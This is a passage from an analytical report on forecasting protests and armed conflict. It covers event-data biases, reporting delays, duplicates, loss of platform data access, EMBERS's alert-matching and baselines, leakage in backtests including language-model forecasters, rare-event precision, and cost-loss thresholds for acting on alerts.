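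Protests seem to be the easiest category for language models to identify. Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, had four small models classify 1,000 events each from Nigeria and Cameroon, using ACLED's categories. The models recognised protests almost perfectly, but their overall accuracy was only 62 to 79 per cent. They often classified battles between armed groups as attacks on civilians. Gemma did this with up to 18 per cent of battles and never made the opposite mistake, so a forecaster who used its labels would overcount attacks on civilians and undercount battles.

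Two models that Muki and Owolabi trained on 81,104 African events from ACLED were right 94 to 97 per cent of the time. But they were given summaries written by ACLED's staff, who had already found the articles and worked out which ones concerned the same event.

*Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models could group documents by the event they describe. The test used 500 documents for the Global Terrorism Database that experts had sorted into 371 events. GPT-4o-mini reproduced 203 of these groups exactly, while the database's existing software reproduced 12. When experts then recorded details such as the place and the number of deaths, suggestions from the model cut their time by 25 per cent. But when an article did not give a detail, most of the models tested identified it as missing only about a quarter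 of the time and otherwise made up an answer.

All three studies used small or cheap models, and today's best models would probably make fewer mistakes. But the results are still relevant because a project that processes millions of articles a month might only be able to afford models like these. The strongest evidence so far is for using language models to help human coders.

### Unreported and late events

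Suppose a system issues 100 alerts and a protest follows 80 of them. If newspapers report 70 per cent of protests, only 56 of the alerts will find a match, and the system's precision will appear to be 56 per cent. The other 24 correct alerts will count as false alarms. If the press is equally likely to report any protest, then

$$\text{measured precision}=\text{true precision}\times\text{share of protests reported}$$

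This may explain some of EMBERS's alerts for Brazil that matched no recorded protest, but nobody can tell how many without a better list of protests.

Missing events can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose newspapers report 60 of 100 protests. The system predicts 48 of those 60 but only 10 of the other 40, which are smaller and leave fewer traces online. Its recall appears to be 80 per cent but is 58 per cent.

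Other events are recorded late. Razakason and colleagues downloaded ACLED's African data every Sunday for nearly a year to see when each event first appeared. On 30 June 2024, the data contained 445 events for the week that began on 17 June. By December, it contained 870 for the same week. Anyone scoring that week's alerts on 30 June would have counted about half of the correct alerts as false alarms, assuming that the late events were as easy to predict as the others.

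The same delay affects models that use recent violence to forecast more violence. The latest week nearly always looks calmer than it was, so a model may predict a decline when there has been none. Forecasters can partly correct for this by *nowcasting*, which means estimating the present from incomplete reports:

$$\text{estimated total}=\frac{\text{events recorded so far}}{\text{share usually recorded by this stage}}$$

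If about 51 per cent of events are usually in the data by then, a forecaster who sees 445 recorded events can estimate a total of about 870. But the share varies, because ACLED recorded deadlier events sooner and tended to record events later in countries with more restricted politics and media. The forecaster therefore needs separate estimates of this share for different countries and types of event. The forecaster also needs saved copies of old versions of the data, because ACLED's time stamp changes whenever somebody edits an entry.

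Delays in recording events matter much less to a historian using the finished record than to a researcher testing a forecasting model. If the researcher tests the model on finished data, it receives event counts that nobody had at the time of the forecast.

### Duplicates

In April 2014, Boko Haram kidnapped hundreds of girls from a school in Chibok, Nigeria, and newspapers around the world covered the story for weeks. The news site FiveThirtyEight used GDELT to examine kidnappings in Nigeria and concluded that they were rising steeply. It later apologised, because GDELT had recorded many reports of the same kidnapping as separate events. GDELT had also put events with no exact location at the centre of the country, which made the area around the capital look unusually dangerous.

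Duplicates do more harm because some events have more of them than others. The press returns most often to events that are deadly, shocking or important to foreign readers, so a single famous attack can look like a wave of attacks. Wang and colleagues mention that some researchers deliberately use repeated reports to measure an event's importance. This is reasonable if they say they are measuring attention and do not present the result as a number of protests.

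### Forecasting the news

EMBERS drew on newspapers, ICEWS and GDELT for its forecasts, and MITRE's event record also came from newspapers. If a newspaper hires a reporter in a provincial city, it will publish more articles about discontent there and also report more of the city's protests. Such articles will then appear to predict protests, even if the number of protests has not changed.

Event counts often change because the sources behind them change. ACLED warns that its counts for Haiti rose by about 5 per cent from January 2025 only because it added three sources. Losing sources can have the opposite effect, so a conflict could appear to subside because fewer people were left to report it. According to ACLED's *The Raleigh Report* (2025), many reliable local sources in conflict zones had scaled down or closed by early 2025, after abrupt changes in the aid industry.

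Pierskalla and Hollenbach found more violence in parts of Africa with mobile phone coverage, and argued that phones helped people to organise it. Weidmann objected that phones also help journalists to find out about violence. As Razakason and colleagues recount, Hollenbach and Pierskalla replied that the link remained when they looked only at events with many deaths, which the press would probably report anyway, and when they assumed that up to 25 per cent of events in areas without phone coverage were missing. This reply is convincing for deadly attacks but less so for small protests, which reporters can miss much more easily. Reporters also hear about protests through the same phones that people use to post about them.

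Some studies define the event they forecast by its news coverage. Kallus, for example, defined significant protests by the amount of mainstream coverage they received. His model might be very useful to an editor, but it could miss a large march that the press ignored.

The best solution is an event record that does not come from the news. The Bolivian roadblock study used one, the state road agency's list of closures, but few countries keep such a record of protests. Adding social media to the event record, as the Crowd Counting Consortium does, captures more small protests but can create the same problem for forecasts based on posts.

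### Whose posts forecasters see

People who post about politics are not typical of the population. The Pew Research Center found in 2019 that the most active tenth of adult Twitter users in the United States wrote 80 per cent of tweets by American adults. Older people, the poor and villagers without a good internet connection also protest, but they are often missing from online data.

Forecasters can use data from an unrepresentative group of users as long as the bias stays the same. If students always tweet more before a protest, their tweets are a useful signal even though most people are not students. But a model trained in 2013 on how many tweets normally come before a march will fail once the students move to TikTok, and their departure may look like a loss of interest in politics.

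Users' locations are also hard to determine. Few tweets in the EMBERS data carried coordinates, and Twitter removed most precise location tags in 2019. User profiles are a poor substitute because a Venezuelan who has lived in Madrid for years may still give Caracas as home, and exiles often post a lot about protests they cannot attend.

Some people run online accounts under false identities. In May 2016, the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts, used two Facebook pages to announce opposing demonstrations outside an Islamic centre in Houston, Texas. People came to both. A program that read event pages would have issued a correct alert but described the organisers wrongly.

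Other manipulation would probably produce false alarms. Anyone with 20 fake accounts could have satisfied the retweet rule in EMBERS. Automated accounts all posting one hashtag would raise the Gini coefficient used to study the Arab Spring. A government could use the same tactics to drown out a real call to protest. The older studies can't show how well their methods would withstand manipulation, because few people then had a reason to fool them.

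### Censored and closed channels

Censors may remove the posts that a forecaster needs. King, Pan and Roberts (2013) found that Chinese censors left up much harsh criticism of officials but removed posts that might lead people to gather in the streets. Yet Qin and colleagues found plenty of posts about protests on Sina Weibo. Both findings can be true, since censors may miss many posts or tolerate talk of small local protests. But the remaining posts probably contain the least information about the protests the government fears most. This problem is worse in an archive collected a year later, because it lacks the posts that censors deleted in the meantime.

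Governments can also cut off the internet. Cloudflare's *Shutdown season* (2025) reports that traffic on several Libyan networks fell by more than half on the afternoon of 16 May 2025, reportedly because of anti-government protests, and did not recover until about two in the morning. One network failed completely. A count of protest words would have fallen sharply during the unrest. Forecasters should also monitor internet traffic, and treat a sudden drop in posts as missing data or even as a warning.

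Many people now organise in places that outsiders cannot search, such as WhatsApp groups and Signal, some because they fear the police and others because it is convenient. Organisers usually don't announce such a move, but the Italian organisers who moved to Signal in October 2026 announced it on Telegram, so a forecaster at least knew that something was missing.

### What researchers can still obtain

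Twitter, now X, used to let approved academics download up to ten million tweets a month for free. It ended this access in 2023 and introduced prices that year under which $5,000 a month bought one million posts. At that rate, collecting the 353 million tweets in the study of activity cascades would take more than 29 years and cost almost $1.8 million. X offers larger volumes to companies under separate contracts, but few university departments could afford them.

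Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for tracking public posts on Facebook and Instagram, in August 2024. Researchers at universities and non-profit organisations can apply to use its replacement, the Meta Content Library, but they mostly have to analyse the posts inside a secure system and cannot freely copy them out. This arrangement works better for studying past protests than for sending same-day alerts.

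The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal right to some data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, qualifying researchers can ask for publicly accessible data, in real time where technically possible. Since October 2025, researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request non-public data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

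These rights cover research into "systemic risks" in the EU, which include harm to public security and civic debate. A university team would have a good case for using them to study how a platform helped riots spread in France, but probably not to forecast protests in Ecuador. The law was also not written to supply police forces or insurers with a stream of alerts.

Event records have become harder to obtain too. According to ACLED's *FAQ*, members with research access receive individual events only after 12 months, although everyone who registers can see up-to-date weekly totals for each province or region. ACLED says it still provides individual events every week to partner organisations and paying customers, but restricts other access because it has to protect its data from misuse. A university team that forecasts protests by city and day must therefore wait a year to check its forecasts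 against ACLED's data, unless it makes a separate arrangement.

As a result, nobody can now run several of the methods described earlier in their original form:

| Method | Data it needed | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| EMBERS search for event pages | Public Facebook events | Facebook closed this search to outside programs in 2018 |
| EMBERS word counts | About 500 million tweets, plus ICEWS | X ended free access, and ICEWS data stop in 2023 |
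| Activity cascades | 353 million tweets and lists of who follows whom | X ended free access |
| HRL's search for announcements | Large samples from Twitter and Tumblr | X ended free access |

A team with enough money could rebuild the Twitter methods with data from X, but it would have to train and test them again because the users have also changed. Replacing ICEWS with POLECAT would require retraining the word-count model, because POLECAT has 18 event types, while ICEWS had more than 250.

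Methods based on Google searches, Wikipedia and news text have survived much better. Researchers can also still read Telegram chats, as Alvisi and Tesconi did in October 2026, as long as organisers keep them public.

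## Testing forecasts: matching rules, baselines and rare events

A team that rebuilds one of these methods with new data has to test it again, and the result will depend a good deal on the rules of the test. The team must decide how closely an alert has to match a protest to count as correct, which simpler forecast to compare the method with, and which days and places to include. EMBERS is a useful example of these decisions because its developers published their scoring rules in detail.

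### Pairing alerts with protests

If EMBERS forecasts a teachers' march in São Paulo on Friday and Brazil has 30 protests that week, a scorer needs a rule for deciding which of them, if any, the alert predicted. Ramakrishnan and colleagues allowed an alert and a protest to form a pair on three conditions:

- EMBERS sent the alert before a newspaper reported the protest.
- Both were in the same country.
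- The predicted and actual dates were no more than seven days apart.

An optional fourth condition required the forecast location to be within 300 kilometres of the actual event. Without it, an alert for São Paulo could match a protest in Manaus, about 2,700 kilometres away.

Each possible pair then received a quality score from 0 to 4, made up of four parts worth up to one point each:

$$QS=DS+LS+ES+PS$$

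The date score $DS$ falls by a seventh of a point for each day between the predicted date $P$ and the event date $E$:

$$DS=1-\frac{\min(|E-P|,\,7)}{7}$$

The place score $LS$ has several versions. One gives a third of a point each for the right country, state and city, and another depends on distance. The event-type score $ES$ gives a third of a point for forecasting unrest at all, a third for the right cause and a third for correctly forecasting whether it would be violent. The population score $PS$ is 1 for the right group and 0 for the wrong one.

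Muthiah and colleagues published one scored pair. On 3 March 2013, EMBERS sent an alert for a protest in Curitiba, the capital of the Brazilian state of Paraná, and gave it a probability of 1.00. The protest that it matched took place in Matinhos, in the same state:

| Part | Alert | Protest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 10 March | 8 March | 1 − 2/7 = 0.71 |
| Place | Curitiba | Matinhos, 84.5 km away | 1 − 84.5/300 = 0.72 |
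| Cause and violence | Wages, non-violent | Housing, non-violent | 0.33 + 0 + 0.33 = 0.66 |
| Group | Education | Education | 1.00 |
| Total | | | 3.09 |

The alert had the wrong date, city and cause, but still scored more than 3.0, the average that IARPA required in the first year. It also counted as a hit towards precision, so its probability of 1.00 received a perfect probability score. The alert might have been useful to somebody who follows teachers' unions across Paraná, but a police chief in Curitiba who prepared for a wages protest on 10 March would probably have called it a false alarm.

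### One protest for each alert

Many alerts can qualify for the same protest, so the scorers allowed each alert and each protest only one match. A program searched for the set of matches with the highest total quality. The scorers repeated this every month, including unmatched alerts from the month before.

The one-to-one rule sensibly stops a single alert for Caracas from counting as a correct forecast of 20 protests there. But the program paired alerts with protests after the protests had happened, choosing the pairs that made the forecasts look best. Critics also objected that it could match an earlier alert to a later protest and a later alert to the earlier protest. The EMBERS team therefore tried a second method, *non-crossing matching*, which keeps the alerts and protests in order of time.

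Keeping to this order can make a large difference. Suppose one alert predicts a student protest in São Paulo on Monday and another predicts a doctors' protest in Rio de Janeiro on Thursday. The doctors march in Rio on Tuesday and the students march in São Paulo on Wednesday. The predicted and actual protests are all peaceful and about the same policy. The original method pairs each alert with the protest by the same group, so each alert is two days off and scores 3.71.

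These pairs cross, because the Monday alert goes with the Wednesday protest. Under the non-crossing rule, the highest total comes from pairing the students' alert with the doctors' march and the doctors' alert with the students' march. Each pair then scores only 2.19, because the city, state and group are wrong. The rule can remove lucky matches, but here it breaks up two good ones, so it works better as a strict check than as the main measure. Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that the rule reduced both the number of matches and the quality score, but EMBERS still consistently beat a base-rate model.

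### Alerts that match by chance

A limit of seven days in either direction covers 15 days, which is a long time in a country where people protest daily. According to Korkmaz and colleagues, the event record for November 2012 to August 2014 contained 4,454 protests in Mexico and 410 in Ecuador, the fewest of the ten countries. That averages about 100 protests per 15 days in Mexico and nine in Ecuador. Under the basic rules, an alert with a random date would almost always have had a protest to match.

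The one-to-one rule limits this only by capping the number of matches. If a country has 100 protests spread over a month, a forecaster who issues 100 alerts with evenly spread dates could match nearly all of them without knowing anything about the protests, and precision and recall would both be close to 100 per cent. With 200 alerts, recall would stay close to 100 per cent and precision would fall to about 50 per cent.

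The published results for one month look rather like this. The last column below follows from the other two, because recall divided by precision equals the number of alerts per protest:

| Country | Recall | Precision | Alerts per recorded protest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 1.00 | 0.45 | 2.2 |
| Argentina | 1.00 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| Mexico | 1.00 | 0.71 | 1.4 |
| Paraguay | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Colombia | 0.59 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

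In countries where EMBERS issued more alerts than there were protests, every protest matched an alert, and where it issued fewer, nearly every alert matched a protest. Ecuador, El Salvador and Uruguay also fit this pattern, and only Chile and Venezuela were clear exceptions. Under such loose matching rules, precision and recall mostly show whether a system issued about the right number of alerts. The alerts may still have contained information, but the evidence of real skill has to come from the quality score.

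### Results against IARPA's targets

Besides lead time, IARPA set targets for four other measures. Muthiah and colleagues report these results, with the target in brackets:

| | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2.57 (3.0) | 3.10 (3.25) | 3.40 (3.5) |
| Precision | 0.59 (0.50) | 0.94 (0.65) | 0.87 (0.80) |
| Recall | 0.80 (0.50) | 0.65 (0.65) | 0.79 (0.80) |
| Probability score | 0.72 (0.60) | 0.89 (0.70) | 0.88 (0.85) |

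EMBERS beat its precision target every year but missed its quality target, though by less each time. At month 36 it also missed its recall target by one point. A quality of 3.4 means that the average matched alert lost 0.6 of a point, about what an alert would lose for being two days off and giving the wrong cause. This average excludes alerts that matched nothing, so it somewhat overstates the quality of the alerts as a whole.

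The probability score, which is 1 minus the Brier score, is less impressive than it looks. At month 36, 87 per cent of alerts found a match. Somebody who gave every alert the same probability of 0.87 would have scored

$$1-0.87\times(1-0.87)^2-0.13\times0.87^2\approx0.887$$

which is slightly better than the 0.88 that EMBERS achieved. A constant equal to that year's precision would also have beaten it at months 12 and 24. Nobody could have known the exact figure in advance, but at month 36 any constant between about 0.79 and 0.95 would have done as well as EMBERS. Ramakrishnan and colleagues did find that alerts with higher probabilities were more likely to match a protest. The probabilities therefore put the alerts in a useful order, but their actual values added little.

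### Two baselines from past protests

In September 2013, EMBERS had a quality score of 3.16, while the base-rate model, which used the average protest rate over three months, had a score of 2.5. The gap was about the same in each of the next three months. It was smaller, around 0.5, when the scorers used the strict distance rule.

Muthiah and colleagues also found that EMBERS had almost twice as many perfect scores of 4 as the base-rate model in 2013. This is stronger evidence than the averages, because an alert seldom gets the date, city, cause and group all right by chance. However, a system can get more perfect scores by issuing more alerts, and the comparison does not adjust for that.

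EMBERS shows a much smaller gain over a different baseline, its own history-based model, which also used only past protests. That model averaged 3.0 in a one-month comparison. Of the four models that used online content, the cascade model equalled it and the other three scored lower. The complete system, which combined all five models, reached 3.11. The gain from online content is therefore about 0.1 against this baseline, compared with about 0.7 against the earlier one.

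The two baselines differ so much because the history-based model, unlike the base-rate model, issued alerts mainly for the most regular protests. About two-thirds of the combinations of place, cause, group and day of the week occurred only once in three months, and the history-based model issued no alerts for these.

Even the history-based model's tie with the cascade model depends partly on which countries each one covered. The cascade model issued alerts only for Argentina, where it scored 3.13 to the history-based model's 3.33, and Venezuela, where it scored 2.93 to 2.77. A fair comparison would score two methods on the same protests and allow them the same number of alerts. Without one, it is reasonable to conclude that EMBERS improved on simple repetition, but not that it improved by as much as 0.7.

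### Testing on surprising protests

Most protests in the event record were routine, so a system could score well and still miss all the important ones. The EMBERS team therefore ran a separate test on surprising protests, which they identified with a *maximum-entropy* method. This method uses known totals to estimate how many protests of each kind to expect, and otherwise assumes as little as possible.

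A simple version uses only two totals. If students take part in 20 per cent of protests and Brazil has 30 per cent of them, the best guess without further information is that 6 per cent are student protests in Brazil, or 18 in a month with 300 protests. If these counts vary at random, their standard deviation is about $\sqrt{18}$, or 4.2. The team set the limit at five standard deviations, so 40 student protests in Brazil would count as a surprise and 30 would not.

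The real calculation used three features: cause $i$, group $j$ and country $k$. As Muthiah and colleagues set it out, the program starts by assuming one protest for every combination. It then adjusts each estimate $m_{ijk}$ to fit the recorded totals for each pair of features over the last three months, beginning with cause and group:

$$m_{ijk}\leftarrow m_{ijk}\times\frac{x_{ij+}}{m_{ij+}}$$

Here $x_{ij+}$ is the recorded number of protests with that cause and group across all countries, and $m_{ij+}$ is the current estimate of the same total. The program does the same for cause and country and for group and country, and repeats all three steps until the estimates stop changing. Finally, it scales the estimates to the number of protests in the current month.

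The test identified 13 cases between May 2013 and October 2014, each covering one country in one month. They included Brazil in June and July 2013, the Venezuelan student protests of early 2014, and the Mexican protests over the missing students. EMBERS consistently forecast these increases and the base-rate model did not. In an earlier version of the test, Ramakrishnan and colleagues found that EMBERS scored nearly 0.5 quality points higher than the base-rate model in months with major uprisings. In November 2013, an ordinary month, the two models scored about equally well on the protests that the test selected.

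This is some of the best evidence that online content helped, because it concerns months when the recent past was a poor predictor. But a model based on a three-month average is bound to fail when protests suddenly multiply. A stronger baseline would have been a forecast that next week will be like this week, which predicts much of a surge once it has begun. EMBERS missed the start of the Brazilian surge in June 2013, so its advantage over that baseline may have been much smaller.

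The team's choice of cases also favours EMBERS. They selected months in which a surge happened, which leaves out surges that EMBERS forecast but that never came. In February 2015, for example, EMBERS overestimated the number of protests during a strike by Colombian truck drivers. A balanced test would also examine every month for which EMBERS forecast a surge.

### Fixing the forecasts in advance

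EMBERS was a prospective test, unlike most of the studies described so far. Its forecasts were fixed before anyone knew the outcomes. The second VIEWS competition, on armed conflict, was also prospective. PRIO (2024) put the forecasts of all 23 competing models on a public website so that no team could revise its forecasts unnoticed.

The organisers also supplied simple forecasts for comparison. Hegre and colleagues describe one that predicts no deaths anywhere, one that repeats the last observed number, and the Conflictology benchmark, which for countries uses the previous twelve months of data. The last two are *persistence* baselines, based on the assumption that the near future will resemble the recent past.

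Prospective tests are slow, so researchers who want results sooner usually imitate them with old data, training the model only on what came before the test period. The order matters because unrest comes in waves. If a researcher sets aside random days for testing, the model may train on 9 and 11 June and then predict 10 June, using data from a later day that a real forecast would not have.

*The geometry of conflict* (2026) carefully tests a model called ShapeFinder, which forecast deaths in four half-year periods in 2022 and 2023, each time using only earlier data. The study compared the results with forecasts that VIEWS had issued live. The comparison was not quite equal, because VIEWS had designed its model to forecast up to 36 months ahead, while ShapeFinder's developers chose a horizon of six months. The developers could also try several versions on periods whose outcomes they knew,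 which the VIEWS team could not do.

### Information from the future

A test can give a model information that was not available at the time of the forecast. Researchers call this *leakage*, and it can be very hard to notice. For example, if a researcher fills gaps in a country's economic data with the average for 1990 to 2010 and then tests the model on 2005, the average gives the model information about the years after 2005.

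*Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) re-examined research on predicting civil war, where many scholars believed machine learning greatly outperformed older statistics. It found leakage in four papers, all from leading political science journals. With the errors corrected, the complex models were not substantively better than logistic regression, a method political scientists had used for decades. Estimates of every model's performance were also highly uncertain.

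A language model can pick up later information from web searches as well as from its training data. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, tested whether search engines' date filters keep such information out. They took 393 Metaculus questions whose answers were already known and set Google to return only pages from before each question opened. For 71 per cent of the questions, at least one page still contained important later information, and for 41 per cent, at least one page revealed the answer. DuckDuckGo did worse, at 81 and 55 per cent.

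One question asked whether North Korea would launch another intercontinental missile before 2024. Google returned a 2016 article that did not itself reveal the answer, but a list of related stories on the page mentioned a launch in December 2023. Another question, from 2021, asked whether there would be a war between the United States and Iran by 2024. The search found a timeline of US-Iran relations that ran to 2025 and mentioned no war, so a model could infer that none had happened.

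El Lahib and colleagues then measured the effect of leaks on 93 questions for which at least one page revealed the answer. With pages that contained strong hints or the answer itself, the language model had a Brier score of 0.108. With only clean pages it scored 0.242, barely better than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time. Nearly all of its apparent skill on these questions came from leaks. The effect across all 393 questions would presumably be smaller, since many had no page that revealed the answer.

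The choice of questions can leak the outcome even when a model has no access to the web. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which an earlier study had included among questions resolved by January 2024. The answer has to be yes, because a "no" could not be confirmed until 2036. At least 3.8 per cent of that study's questions had this fault. The ranking of search results can also reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" in pages from before 2020, the results were largely about American politics, although the date had no special meaning there until the 2021 Capitol riot.

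Telling a language model to ignore later events does not reliably stop it from using them. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that models cannot reliably tell whether a piece of information was already known on a given date. It proposes a program that splits the model's reasoning into separate claims, checks the date of each one and makes the model try again if any claim is too recent.

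Researchers can also suspect leakage where there is none. They often test for it by comparing a model's scores on events before and after its training data ends, but a model may do worse on later events simply because its background knowledge is out of date. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) separated the two effects and found no significant leakage in five models that had looked suspicious, at least around the dates it tested. A good score on past events therefore does not prove leakage, but it is much weaker evidence of forecasting skill than a good score on events that had not yet happened when the forecasts were made.

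### Choosing the best result afterwards

A researcher can follow all of these rules and still get an inflated score by trying many versions of a method and reporting the best. In their study of Google searches, Qi and colleagues compared pairs of search terms drawn from five Spanish words, out of a possible ten pairs. For Mexico, they presented the results for "huelga" and "manifestación" because that pair had scored highest on the same protests. They also reported the other scores, but the highest one is still probably too high.

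Coin tosses show how large this effect can be. If ten people each toss a coin to predict whether there will be a protest in each of 71 weeks, the length of the Mexican test, they will be right about half the time. The best of the ten will on average be right about 59 per cent of the time, and will probably fall back to 50 per cent the next year. Choosing the best pair on one set of weeks and reporting its score on another avoids this problem.

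The same applies to the thresholds that Korkmaz and colleagues chose using their test days, and to the quiet cases that Timoneda and Wibbels chose from places without recent protests. Such choices can be reasonable for research, but a police force cannot limit its alerts to the places that are easy to forecast, because it does not know in advance which those will be.

### Why good models raise so many false alarms

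Even a test with none of these faults can mislead readers when the event is rare, as the invented example of conflict onsets showed. The model in that example raised false alarms in 20 per cent of quiet cases, but cutting that rate to 5 per cent does not solve the problem. If riots occur on 100 of 10,000 city-days (a city-day is one city observed for one day), the other 9,900 are quiet. A model that catches 80 per cent of the riots and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of the quiet days produces 80 hits and 495 false alarms. Of its 575 alarms, 80 are correct, a precision of 14 per cent.

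In general, if $b$ is the base rate, $r$ the recall and $f$ the share of quiet days with an alert,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{rb}{rb+f(1-b)}$$

With the same recall and the same 5 per cent of quiet days, the formula gives:

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50% | 94% |
| 10% | 64% |
| 1% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 1.6% |

Even with a model that already looks very good, a developer who wanted half of the alerts to be right at a base rate of 1 per cent would have to cut false alarms sixfold, from 5 per cent of quiet days to about 0.8 per cent, without missing more riots.

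The AUC does not reflect this problem. To calculate it, a researcher lowers the threshold step by step, plots recall against the share of quiet days with an alert, and measures the area under the curve. Recall depends only on days with riots, and the other figure only on quiet days, so the number of quiet days per riot does not affect the AUC. If the scores of the model in this example follow normal distributions, its AUC is about 0.96 in every row of the table.

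A researcher can raise the AUC by adding places that never have unrest. Suppose a model distinguishes riot days from quiet days in large cities only slightly better than guessing, with an AUC of 0.6, but always gives villages a lower risk than cities. If villages supply half of the quiet cases, its AUC is 0.8. If they supply nine-tenths, its AUC is 0.96, although the model is no better at warning a city. For rare events, precision and recall at a stated threshold are more informative, provided that the test has the same base rate as real life.

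### Questions to ask about an accuracy claim

1. Did somebody outside the team receive the forecasts before the outcomes were known? If not, check that the model used only data available on each forecast date, including any web pages it searched.
2. How far could an alert be from an event in days and kilometres and still count as correct? Work out how often an alert with a random date would pass.
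3. How common was the event in the test, and is it equally common where people will use the forecasts?
4. How well did "the same as last week" or "the same as last year" do on exactly the same cases?
5. When did the researchers choose the threshold, the keywords and the quiet cases? If they chose them after seeing the results, look for a second test on new data.
6. Does the average include missed events and false alarms, or only successful alerts?
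7. How many separate events did the test contain? A model that catches eight out of ten could have a true recall anywhere between about 44 and 97 per cent.
8. How many alerts would a user receive in a month, and how many of them would be wrong? If the claim gives only an AUC or an overall accuracy, ask for these two numbers.

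## Weighing false alarms against missed events

How often an alert has to be right depends on how much harm false alarms and missed events each do, so two users of the same forecast can reasonably choose different thresholds. A haulage company might use a roadblock forecast that is wrong half the time, because a detour costs it little. A mayor who kept cancelling the street market on forecasts that were wrong as often would soon frustrate the traders.

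### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that a response costs $C$ whether or not the event happens, and that without it the event would cause a loss of $L$. Suppose also, for now, that the response prevents the whole loss. If the probability of the event is $p$, somebody who acts pays $C$ for certain, and somebody who does nothing loses $pL$ on average. Acting is cheaper when

$$C<pL,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p>\frac{C}{L}$$

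The rule comes from weather forecasting. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies it to Aesop's fable. When the boy cries wolf, six villagers leave their work for an hour, at a cost of $10 each, or $60 in total. A wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. The cost is a tenth of the loss, so the boy should cry wolf whenever he thinks the chance of a wolf is above 10 per cent, even though he will often be wrong.

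Few responses to unrest prevent the whole loss. A shopkeeper who boards up the windows saves the glass but not the day's takings. If the response prevents a share $e$ of the loss, somebody who acts still loses $(1-e)pL$ on average, and the rule becomes

$$C+(1-e)\,pL<pL,\qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{C}{eL}$$

If the boards cost $500 and a riot would cost the shop $5,000, the threshold is 10 per cent when the boards prevent the whole loss and 25 per cent when they prevent 40 per cent of it. If they prevented less than 10 per cent, they would not be worth buying even if a riot were certain. The same formula applies to a response that either works completely or fails, with $e$ as its chance of success. A foreign ministry whose mediation works one time in 20 needs a threshold 20 times higher than if it always worked.

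The rule also assumes that the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that events forecast at 30 per cent happen 30 per cent of the time. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a weather-forecasting model, states that $C/L$ is the best threshold when calibration is perfect. If a model gives 40 per cent to events that happen only 20 per cent of the time, a user whose $C/L$ is 0.3 will act on those forecasts and lose money on average. The user can correct this by finding the forecast value at which past events happened 30 per cent of the time and using it as the threshold.

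Precision across all alerts is a poor guide to whether the alert threshold is right, because the most confident alerts raise the average. Suppose a system issues an alert whenever it puts the probability of an event above 10 per cent. If its probabilities are accurate and spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, only 45 per cent of its alerts will be false alarms. But alerts issued at just over 10 per cent will be wrong nearly nine times in ten, and those are the ones a slightly higher threshold would remove.

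### Two thresholds for roadblocks in Bolivia

Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti report how their hybrid model's one-day roadblock forecasts performed at two thresholds. At 0.39, the model caught 78 per cent of roadblock days and 51 per cent of its alerts were correct. At 0.60, it caught only 20 per cent, and 66 per cent of its alerts were correct. For every 100 days with roadblocks, there were about 143 without:

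| Threshold | Roadblocks caught | Roadblocks missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 78 | 22 | 74 |
| 0.60 | 20 | 80 | 10 |

The lower threshold avoids 58 misses but raises 64 more false alarms, so it is better if a miss costs more than $64/58$, or about 1.1, times as much as a false alarm. A miss costs $L-C$ here, since a company that had received an alert would have paid $C$ for the detour. The two thresholds are equally good when $L$ is about 2.1 times $C$, a cost-loss ratio of 0.48.

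To put this in money, suppose that a roadblock costs a company $3,000 if it catches the trucks, and that a detour avoids the whole loss. Over the same 243 days, the company would pay:

| Policy | Detour costs $1,000 | Detour costs $1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Never take the detour | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Take it every day | $243,000 | $364,500 |
| Follow alerts at 0.39 | $218,000 | $294,000 |
| Follow alerts at 0.60 | $270,000 | $285,000 |
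| Perfect forecast | $100,000 | $150,000 |

With the cheaper detour, the 0.60 threshold is worse than having no forecast and taking the detour every day. With the dearer one, it is the best of the imperfect policies. Meteorologists summarise such comparisons as *relative economic value*, which *GenCast* also uses:

$$V=\frac{\text{cost of the best fixed policy}-\text{cost with the forecast}}{\text{cost of the best fixed policy}-\text{cost with a perfect forecast}}$$

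A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast that saves nothing scores 0. The better threshold scores 0.17 for the company with the cheap detour and 0.10 for the company with the expensive one. These savings are modest, but a company with many trucks might well pay for them.

Other users would gain nothing. Protesters blocked roads on 24 per cent of days without an alert at 0.39, so anyone with a cost-loss ratio below 0.24 would do better to prepare every day. Ambulance services may have a ratio this low. Vargas Sainz and Berón Curti cite cases of patients who died when roadblocks kept them from hospital. Anyone with a ratio above 0.66 would lose money even by following the alerts at 0.60.

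The real savings would probably be a little smaller, because the researchers chose the threshold, 0.39, that gave the highest F1 score on the same days they used for testing. F1 also doesn't include the cost of roadblocks or detours. For forecasts seven days ahead, the same procedure gave a threshold of 0.25, which produced alerts on 1,604 of 1,755 days (91 per cent), too often for almost anyone to use them.

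The paper's trial forecast for June 2026 instead labelled a day "High Risk" if its probability was in the top fifth of past forecasts. This rule keeps the number of alerts manageable, but it too ignores the consequences of false alarms and missed events. The paper's most practical suggestion is to use a threshold of 0.60 for decisions with high fixed costs, such as rerouting heavy cargo.

### Letting analysts choose

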